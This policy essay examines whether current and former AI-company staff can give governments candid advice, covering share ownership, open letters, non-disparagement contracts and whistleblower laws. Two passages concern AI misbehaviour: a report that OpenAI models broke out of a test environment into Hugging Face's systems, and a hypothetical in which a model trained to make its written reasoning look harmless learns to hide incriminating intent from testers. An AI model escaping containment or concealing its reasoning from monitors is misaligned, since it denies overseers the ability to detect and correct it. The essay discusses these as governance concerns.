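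Officials can also benefit personally from being tough. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang find that US regulators who move between government and industry issue more enforcement actions and oversee more complex rules than those who do not. Zheng's *The revolving door* proposes a "market expansion" theory, in which officials gain by increasing demand for the services they will later sell. For example, a lawyer who helps write a rule that few others understand can later sell advice on it. The resulting regulation may be stricter but also needlessly complicated.

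### Influence without a job or a fee

The FDA and SEC studies compare people who had industry ties, or later formed them, with colleagues who did not, so they cannot detect any influence that affects both groups equally. The legal scholar James Kwak, writing about the 2008 financial crisis, called one such influence cultural capture. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, consider higher in status, or know personally. An official who studied with bankers, admires their mathematical skill and meets them every week may accept their view of a risk without feeling that she has done them a favour.

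Cultural capture is hard to measure. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive and turn to a different risk, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) summarises as the exposure of regulators to cultural bias through the heads of the SEC's divisions. Some evidence on ordinary trial lawyers goes against a simple version of the theory. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between the results of SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those of other SEC lawyers. However, the other lawyers may have absorbed the same outlook at law school or in the office, in which case no difference would appear.

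Lurie and colleagues' odd result about competitors would also make sense if members with ties to any drug company tended to sympathize with the industry. Pham-Kanter's larger study counts against that explanation, since it found no detectable bias among members with ties across the industry.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a cruder method, which she called information capture. US agencies generally have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule. A company can send so much technical material that officials spend their time working through it, while groups with less money give up trying to follow. Even if every document is accurate, the company gains influence because it has largely decided what the officials work on.

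The testimony that FDA committees hear in their public sessions can be very one-sided. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* reports that 82% of 1,481 statements from 2015 to 2023 supported approval and 11% opposed it. Of the speakers, 43% disclosed a conflict of interest. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, speakers with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of testifying in favour. This association is stronger than the one Pham-Kanter found for committee members whose only ties were to the sponsor, perhaps because no one screens the speakers.

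Many of the speakers were patients or relatives who knew the disease firsthand and had good reason to want a treatment, so their testimony was worth hearing. But even a committee that had removed every member with a financial tie would have heard roughly seven supporters for each opponent. A small government AI office could face the same problem if developers sent it hundreds of pages about each new model and nobody outside the companies had the resources to reply.

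### What carries over to AI

The contrast between patent examiners and SEC lawyers suggests that the prospect of a company job will affect some kinds of AI advice more than others. A government tester who finds a dangerous flaw that the developer missed has shown a skill that developers look for when hiring, so wanting such a job could make her more thorough. An official who recommends delaying a release, or requiring outside tests by law, would cost developers money. Her position is closer to the patent examiner's, so the greater worry is that she will be too lenient.

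A patent examiner who annoys one law firm can apply to dozens of others, but an adviser who wants to work on the largest AI models can choose between only a handful of companies. If most of those companies oppose a rule, she risks displeasing nearly all her possible employers by supporting it.

Governments can learn little about AI advice from the FDA's experience with advisory committee members who had ties to several companies, because approving one drug can hurt the sponsor's competitors, while an industry-wide AI rule could hurt every developer at once.

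The sums are also far larger in AI. In the period that Lurie and colleagues studied, the FDA automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in a company that the meeting was likely to affect. At the price of Anthropic's public offering, about 1,200 shares would have exceeded the $100,000 limit. The employee's $8 million gain on her options was 80 times that limit. The drug studies therefore provide almost no evidence about how people with stakes of that size behave. The effect might be much greater, or it might level off once a stake is large enough to matter.

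Excluding people with financial ties was practical for the FDA because it could usually find someone else. In seven of the 16 committees that Lurie and colleagues examined, members with declared conflicts made up 20% or less of appearances. Medical schools and hospitals train many specialists who have treated the disease in question and own no shares in the sponsor. People gain frontier AI experience mainly by working at companies that pay staff partly in shares, so a strict limit would exclude far more of the people who know the most.

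Bias in advice about AI would also be harder to detect. A drug committee answers a fairly definite question using clinical trial results, and its members' votes are recorded. An AI adviser may influence a decision through a conversation or a comment on a draft, and nobody can say afterwards what she would have advised if she hadn't owned shares. Even an AI committee that recorded its votes would produce little data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 60% to 69%, researchers would need about 430 independent votes from members with ties and as many from members without. A committee with ten of each would have to vote on 43 questions.

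These studies do not cover two groups. The first is people who act for the regulator while employed by a company, such as the aircraft makers' employees who help certify their own firms' planes in the United States. The second is people who joined a company because its technology worried them. Some safety researchers at AI developers hold valuable shares in their company and also believe that its products could cause a catastrophe, so their financial interests may conflict with their convictions.

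## Do safety researchers inside the companies advise against their employers' interests?

Safety researchers at frontier developers look for dangerous behaviour in AI models and try to prevent it. An official who relies on their advice needs to know whether they will still speak plainly when doing so could hurt their employer. Three kinds of evidence would help to show that they do:

- Employees recommend a policy that would cost their employer money.
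- Employees and their employer take opposite sides on the same bill.
- People say the same thing after they leave the company or give up their shares.

If researchers give harsher warnings after leaving a company, those still there may be holding something back. The effect of selling shares is harder to study, because companies don't usually disclose when individual researchers sell.

### When staff and company disagree

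California's SB 1047 allows the most direct comparison, because developers and their staff took positions on the same text. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It covered models that cost $100 million or more to train. Their developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol, be honest about how they followed it, and undergo audits. They could also have been liable for foreseeable harm, and employees who reported dangers to the state would have been legally protected.

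OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that the federal government should handle national security risks and that companies might leave California. Google and Meta also sent Wiener objections, according to ThePrint. Anthropic (2024) had asked for amendments and got many of them. The same day OpenAI wrote to Wiener, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

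In September, 113 current and former employees of AI companies publicly backed the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their view that it was "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test for severe harms. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that 37 of them worked for companies that opposed it: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Some current employees therefore do give governments advice that their employers have argued against. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah also signed, but his signature is much weaker evidence of this because his company had already come to support the bill.

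The thirty-seven signatories are a tiny part of those companies' workforces, and they chose to come forward. Their signatures show that dissent exists, but an official can't use them to estimate how common it is.

The bill's cost to the companies is also hard to estimate. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, called its requirements "extremely light-touch" in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) and said developers had already promised most of them voluntarily. But three large companies objected to the bill, which suggests they expected it to cost them something, and the liability could have been expensive.

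Signing a letter puts much less of an employee's money at risk than giving decisive advice. Suppose an Anthropic employee would lose $415,000 if a new rule cut the share price by 5%. If her signature made the rule 0.1 percentage points more likely, signing would cost her $415 on average. If she were a minister's main adviser and her recommendation made the rule 30 percentage points more likely, it would cost her about $125,000. Someone who signs letters readily might therefore hesitate to recommend the same rule to a minister. The people who backed SB 1047 probably faced a greater risk to their careers than to their finances.

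Anthropic and the former OpenAI employees both favoured the bill but disagreed about its protections for whistleblowers who report their company to the authorities. Anthropic complained that the protections were too broad and open to abuse. Saunders and Kokotajlo gave them as a reason to pass the bill, since a developer's staff will be the first to know if it does something seriously unsafe.

Staff have also urged their employers to turn down possible contracts. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that hundreds of employees at the two companies asked their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and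 OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatories were not all safety researchers, and they were advising their managers rather than a government.

### When the company endorses the warning

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, had about ten times as many signatories as the letter on SB 1047, but it is weaker evidence of whether staff will contradict their employer. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development across the industry. They did not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter followed an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

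*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list made that day, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 people at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Employees of either company who signed were therefore agreeing with their management.

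The request would not cost the companies much, since they could keep selling their products while governments worked on the tools. An actual slowdown could be very expensive, but the signatories wanted one that applied across the industry, so no company would lose customers to a rival that didn't slow down.

Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people who signed the letter did so anonymously. Some may have feared their managers, and others may just have wanted to avoid attention from strangers. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The rest may have disagreed with the letter or never got round to signing it.

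Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks it deliberately avoids spelling out the full danger so that people with different views could sign it. He quotes a critic, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who objected that "emerging risks" could refer to today's security failures or to machines replacing humanity. A minister who read only the letter could easily assume the first meaning when many signatories intended the second.

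Seventy signatories added comments, which are more revealing because nobody else had to agree to them. In akrolsmir's copy, an Anthropic employee calls for immediate binding regulation, and a Google employee worries that the company is contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. Someone who trains models at OpenAI fears every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. But another Anthropic employee does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, and another OpenAI employee wants the United States to keep its lead. An official would probably learn more by interviewing ten of these people separately than by counting the signatures.

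### What people say after they leave

Giving up money in order to speak is better evidence of sincerity than signing a letter. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he chose to give up the equity he had already earned so that he could criticise the company, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI later said it would not enforce the agreements that barred departing employees from criticising it, but he had to choose before he knew that.

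In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked developers not to punish employees who criticised them over risks, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent organisations. Five of the 13 signatories still worked for a developer. Four of these, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous, and only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. Six of the eight former employees gave theirs. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that current staff are more guarded than former staff.

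California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of SB 1047 by quoting the letter. But Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories offered few details. The signatories said confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, so officials learned that insiders were worried but learned little about what they had seen.

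Two months later, Saunders and Kokotajlo alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures, and that it had fired one of their colleagues partly for raising security concerns. These claims are more specific and therefore more useful to officials, who can ask the company for its records and its side of the story.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising its valuation. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He still owns OpenAI shares, so strict rules for the whole industry could cost him money.

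Coxon signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier" while he worked at Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that after resigning, he suggested that a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary. He may have changed his mind over the summer, or he may have believed this all along and felt free to say it only after he left. Either way, an official who relied on the letter would have had a poor idea of what he was prepared to say six weeks later.

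Two serving Anthropic employees publicly supported what Coxon had said, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Hubinger's reply is perhaps the best example of a serving safety researcher saying something that could hurt his employer.

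Coxon's warning was mostly a forecast, so he gave officials an informed opinion but no incident to investigate. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what the pressure to race would do.

He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press, but admit their fears in private. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* includes the claim in a translation of his posts. If he is right, governments would learn more from confidential interviews than from public statements. But this is one person's account of private conversations, and outsiders can't easily check it.

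### Research that companies hold back

Officials also learn from the papers company researchers publish, and managers can influence that evidence without changing any researcher's opinion. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made publication harder, with a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that it considered strategic. One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had stopped research showing that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to DeepMind said it did not block papers about security.

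In December 2025, WIRED reported a similar dispute at OpenAI. Four people told the magazine that the company had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left that September, had written to colleagues that his team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI said it had broadened the team's work. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them.

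Both reports rely heavily on unnamed sources, and some of the delays may only have protected trade secrets. Dropping unwelcome results would be more worrying. Suppose a company's economists complete ten studies, of which five find large job losses and five find small ones. If managers release all the reassuring studies but only one of the others, officials will see five reassuring results out of six, even though every economist reported honestly.

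An official who meets a company researcher could ask what the company decided not to publish, although a confidentiality agreement may stop the researcher from answering.

### Sincere warnings can still serve the company

In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed that letter, rejects two common suspicions about the signatories: that they want regulatory capture and that they are exaggerating their products' power. He believes every signatory he knows is sincere. They may well be, but their warnings can still help their employers.

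The idea that warnings are advertising fits some of them better than others. Investors may value a company more highly if they hear that its models are extraordinarily powerful, but probably not if they hear that it broke its own safety procedures or has no plan for a danger its own researchers take seriously. Advertising also doesn't explain well why Kokotajlo gave up his shares, or why Coxon left before his own shares vested. It remains a possible motive for executives who warn about AI while raising money to build it, since their warnings align with their financial interests.

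Another objection is that safety rules protect large companies from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. The House Science Committee Democrats published a letter to the speaker of California's Assembly warning that SB 1047 could cement the dominance of large AI companies. But Anthropic expected the bill to affect large developers and largely exempt smaller ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to it, which suggests they didn't expect it to favour them.

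Other proposals are harder to judge. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter about open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It instead published its own position, in which Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", meaning the training of new models on large numbers of another model's answers. Amodei was worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments, and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weights models. But a crackdown would also hinder competitors that use distillation, so his support for one does not show whether safety or profit matters more to him. An industry-wide slowdown is hard to judge for the same reason, because it would delay the leading companies' revenue but might also keep them in the lead.

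Companies sometimes ask for more oversight. OpenAI, for example, sought more money for the US government's AI testing centre. In its letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI also said it had endorsed a federal bill to give the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, the backing of Congress. But a testing centre that depends on companies' cooperation burdens them much less than a law with penalties, so OpenAI's support for the centre isn't evidence that it would accept stricter rules. Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for AI regulation but opposed it when California produced an actual bill.

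Safety researchers may also choose their employers partly because they share the company's beliefs. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. He said that people there believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves despite the risks. Daniel Ziegler was willing to criticise a developer, signing "A Right to Warn" as a former OpenAI employee, but he now works for Anthropic too.

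Differences in who works for the companies could distort advice even if money had no influence. Suppose half of all safety researchers think no company should be building frontier models, and these researchers are a quarter as likely as the others to work for a developer. They would then make up 20% of the developers' safety staff. A government that consulted the developers' safety staff would find that 80% supported continuing, although the field as a whole was evenly divided. Making the advisers sell their shares would not change that figure.

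Letters and resignations cannot show how strong this effect is, because nearly everyone involved had chosen to work for a developer. The effect probably matters little when an official asks whether a particular safeguard works, but an official who asks whether anyone should be building these models would also need to hear from researchers who turned the companies down.

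## What confidentiality agreements stop former staff from telling governments

Former employees of frontier developers can often speak more freely than current ones, but contracts they signed with those companies may bind them for years, a complaint made in "A Right to Warn." How much a government can learn from them depends on what they signed and whether any law overrides it when they talk to an official.

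### How contracts keep people quiet

Technology companies commonly ask new staff to sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid them to reveal confidential information and usually still apply after they leave. Such an agreement would stop a former researcher from telling an official how an unreleased model did in a test, but not from explaining published research or using her general professional skills. Under trade-secret law, a company can also sue someone who wrongly reveals valuable information that it has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, whether or not the contract mentions it.

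A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and based on public facts. A researcher who had signed only this could summarise the company's published safety report for a minister, but she couldn't say she thought the testing was careless. This is a serious loss because the minister often needs her judgement more than a summary.

Some contracts also forbid people to mention a particular clause or the whole agreement. Suppose an official talks to ten former employees of one company. Four have serious concerns, but a non-disparagement clause silences two of them, so she hears from only two critics. If she knew that the clause bound half of all former staff, she could guess that the true number was nearer four. But if nobody may mention the clause, she has no reason to adjust her estimate and will probably assume that the other eight are satisfied.

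Control over shares makes all these terms harder to refuse. Vested shares are those an employee has already earned, usually by staying for a set time. If the company can cancel them, someone who won't sign its exit agreement loses past pay. A private company can also apply milder pressure, because former staff can usually sell their shares only when it arranges or permits a sale, and it may exclude people it dislikes. A stock-market listing removes most of this milder pressure. Once the waiting period after Anthropic's listing ends, its former employees should be able to sell on the open market without relying on the company's goodwill.

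### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked leavers to sign

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two senior figures in OpenAI's safety research, left the company on 14 May 2024. Three days later, the news site Vox described the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. According to the passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, it banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

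Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never used the provision and that he had not known about it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he added that it should never have been in any of the company's documents. Vox then published documents with Altman's signature that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. Even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's shares, the threat could still work, because a departing employee with a week to decide could not know whether the company would carry it out.

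On 23 May, OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company was releasing most of them from their promise not to criticise it, except where both sides had made that promise. *OpenAI Fallout* questioned whether every former employee had received the message, since anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* invited former employees who were free to speak to announce it publicly. An official can use such a list to see who is free, but a missing name proves little, because some people will not have bothered to reply.

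The May release let former OpenAI employees criticize the company but still required them to protect confidential information. In July 2024, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for reporting a violation. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. Although unproven, the complaint exposed a gap in the May announcement, because former employees who called the company reckless might still be unable to show officials their evidence.

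That summer, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged on an online forum that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into its severance agreements, and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested shares, had been removing them since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns about the company.

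One of these agreements had bound Neel Nanda, a signatory of "A Right to Warn". He says in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he signed a concealed non-disparagement clause in return for cash when he left Anthropic in 2022, after six months there. He had no shares to lose. Anthropic released him when he asked, apparently after the letter came out in June 2024. If so, the letter's readers could not have known that the only current employee of an AI company to sign by name had promised not to criticise Anthropic.

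Anthropic's terms were milder than OpenAI's, because people who refused them gave up an extra payment rather than shares they had already earned. But an official who spoke to a former employee of either company could not tell whether that person was free to criticise it.

OpenAI has since published its policy on how staff can raise concerns, and Anthropic set up an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its own safety policy. These routes are for people who have something to report, and don't settle what a former employee may say in answer to an official's questions. McCandlish also said that Anthropic would keep honouring its remaining obligations, such as those in mutual agreements, so an official should still ask each adviser what she signed and when.

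### When the law overrides the contract

Several laws stop companies from using contracts or secrecy law to silence people who report wrongdoing. These laws differ in whom they protect and whom those people may tell.

| Law | Who can rely on it | What they may disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone, including former staff | Possible violations of securities law | SEC staff |
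| Trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual | Trade secrets, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | US federal, state or local officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or investigators inside the company |
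| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Current, former and future workers, contractors and shareholders | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | The company, designated national authorities and EU bodies; the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal regulators, the Justice Department, Congress or a supervisor |

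The SEC can punish a company for the wording of a contract alone. In 2015, in its first case under Rule 21F-17, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality form used in internal investigations, although it knew of nobody the form had silenced. The complaint about OpenAI therefore focused on what the agreements said.

The trade-secret immunity dates from 2016, and employers have to mention it in contracts that cover confidential information. An employer that doesn't can still sue an employee for revealing a trade secret, but it can't collect extra damages or legal fees under the federal law.

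The last law in the table, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is not yet in force. Workers who report dangers in nuclear power or aviation already have their own whistleblower laws, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill*. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI bill with sponsors from both parties. Twenty-two groups have backed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In late September, Grassley also tried to pass the AI bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs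 Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

State protections are uncertain too. A Utah bill would have let AI whistleblowers sue, but it died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). One sponsor's office told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. That sponsor explained in November that the bill would let more protective state laws stand, so it is unclear what would happen to the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53.

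### A lawful practice that worries an official

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read it for signs that the model intends to deceive someone. Suppose a company trains its model to make this reasoning look tidy and harmless. The model might learn to leave out anything incriminating, and testers would lose a useful warning sign. Suppose also that no law forbids this training and the company has never promised to avoid it. An official at the US government's AI testing centre calls a researcher who left the company last year. The official asks whether the company trained the model this way, how much difference it made, and whether the government should worry.

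Rule 21F-17 does not help the researcher, because the official does not work for the SEC and the practice does not violate securities law. If the company had told investors that it never trained models this way, the same facts might show that it had misled them. She could then report that to the SEC, but the rule would still not cover her conversation with the testing centre.

The trade-secret immunity looks more promising, since she would be speaking in confidence to a federal official. But it applies only if she speaks solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and she doesn't suspect one. The statute also protects her only from claims under trade-secret law and does not mention breach of contract, so the company could argue that her non-disclosure agreement still applied.

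SB 53 covers some dangers that break no law, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that it sets a high threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The researcher thinks the practice weakens a safeguard, not necessarily that it could cause harm on that scale. If she trained models instead of assessing their risks, the law may never have protected her. The law also refers to employees, without expressly including former ones.

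The EU directive covers former staff, and its definition of a breach includes acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without breaking its letter. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful AI models to evaluate them. A former employee could argue that a company defeats the purpose of that rule if it trains away the evidence that testers rely on. The directive might well protect her if she reported this to the EU's AI Office, but it would not protect advice to an American official, and a court in California might not apply European law to her contract.

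Grassley's bill comes closest to covering our researcher. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone broke the law, as long as they acted in good faith. Sayidali and colleagues think the bill's main strength is that it covers a "substantial and specific" danger even when the conduct is legal. They imagine an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment, as one did in July 2026. They write that it is unclear whether she could safely have warned the government under present law. The bill would help that employee much more than our researcher, who hasn't identified a specific danger and may think only that the practice deserves a closer look.

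Much ordinary technical advice can depend on confidential experience without revealing any wrongdoing or danger. An official may want to know, for example, which of two tests is more reliable, how a rival company handles the same problem, or whether a proposed rule would be practical.

These laws give the least protection to former staff who want to share reassuring evidence. Suppose the researcher believes the practice did no harm and wants to describe the company's internal results to show why. Her account could save the government from writing a pointless rule, but none of these laws would protect her because she would have no danger to report. A government that relied on whistleblower law to hear from former staff would therefore learn about a larger share of the alarming results than of the reassuring ones.

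Legal uncertainty may be enough to keep her quiet. If a lawyer told her there was a 2% chance the company would sue and that her defence would cost $500,000, the expected cost of one unpaid conversation would be $10,000. The bill's remedies also suit her situation poorly. Legisletter's *S. 1792* describes reinstatement and double back pay, which would help an employee who had lost her job but not one who had resigned a year earlier. Legal 500 adds that the bill, unlike the SEC's programme, offers no reward.

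Current employees might also have trouble using the remedies, since retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may well have become more cautious either way.

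If the official who telephoned worked for AISI in London, the American laws would help even less, because the trade-secret immunity and SB 53 name only American authorities. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers dangers to health or safety even if nobody has broken the law, and voids any clause that forbids a protected disclosure. But it sets stricter conditions for telling most outsiders than for telling an employer or an official body on a prescribed list. Like the American laws, it covers reporting a problem, not answering an official's general questions.

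The official can still learn a good deal without asking for secrets. He could ask the researcher how any developer would find out whether this kind of training had spoiled the reasoning, and which records the tests would produce. She could answer from published work and general skill. He could then ask the company precise questions about the facts, guided by her frontier experience. The company might refuse to answer, however, and a non-disparagement agreement could still make her nervous about explaining why the practice is risky.

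### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some information from all outsiders. A competitor that learned how a developer trained its best model could copy work that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A hostile state could use the same information, and a criminal could exploit a weakness in a safeguard before the company fixed it.

Telling an official a company's secrets in confidence is much safer than publishing them, but they can still get out. Hackers break into government systems, and an official who hears a secret may later work for a rival. It is a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without authority, which gives a company some protection but doesn't help it find out who leaked. Even a careful official who talks to former staff from five developers could reveal one company's plans through the questions she asks former staff from another.

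Former employees can also be wrong. They may have left angry, seen only part of a project or misremembered a result, and the company may be unable to reply without disclosing private details about them. But if a contract prevents an allegation from reaching an official, the official cannot check it with the company.

These arguments justify non-disclosure agreements much better than the other restrictions. A company can protect its training methods without stopping people from criticising its public safety report. It has even less reason to stop them from saying that they promised not to criticise it. Threatening to take away shares that someone has already earned is also hard to defend, since the company could instead sue over any secret that person revealed.

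### Letting former staff answer questions

Companies could solve much of the problem by changing their contracts to let former staff answer safety questions from named government bodies, provided those bodies keep the answers confidential. The contracts could still bar former staff from sharing a model's trained parameters, the exact recipe for training it or customers' data, which officials rarely need.

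"A Right to Warn" called for anonymous reporting, which would help people who want to raise concerns. The researcher in the example could speak freely only if the exception also covered answers to an official's questions, including answers that make the company look good.

A promise from the company depends on its goodwill, so former staff may doubt that it will last. Chuck Grassley's office argues in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage people from going to the federal government at all. Congress could go further than Grassley's bill by extending the trade-secret immunity to confidential answers given to authorised officials who ask about AI safety, and by making contracts that forbid such answers unenforceable. If the law covered existing agreements, it would also help people who signed years ago. Companies might respond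 by sharing sensitive work with fewer of their own staff, and the government would have to show that it could keep the information secure.

Governments can also order people to answer. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for testimony or documents, and a private confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from obeying it. Some witnesses ask for a subpoena because a company can hardly blame them for obeying the law. Congress may soon use this power more often. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) tracks incoming committee chairs' promises to investigate technology companies. In Europe, the AI Office can demand information from the developers themselves.

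Subpoenas work better for facts than for advice. A witness with her lawyer beside her will usually answer the question she is asked and little more, so the committee needs to know what to ask. In the example, it could find out whether the company had trained the model's reasoning to look harmless. An official would probably need several long, informal conversations with the researcher to find out how much that matters, and the researcher would have to feel safe enough to say when she was unsure.

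## Former company staff as advisers, and how fast their knowledge ages

Even a former employee who is free to answer every question can only describe the company as it was when she left. Some of what she knows will be out of date within weeks, but other parts may help an official for years.

### What three recruits brought to government

Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving left frontier developers to join the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined its American counterpart. The three had quite different kinds of experience.

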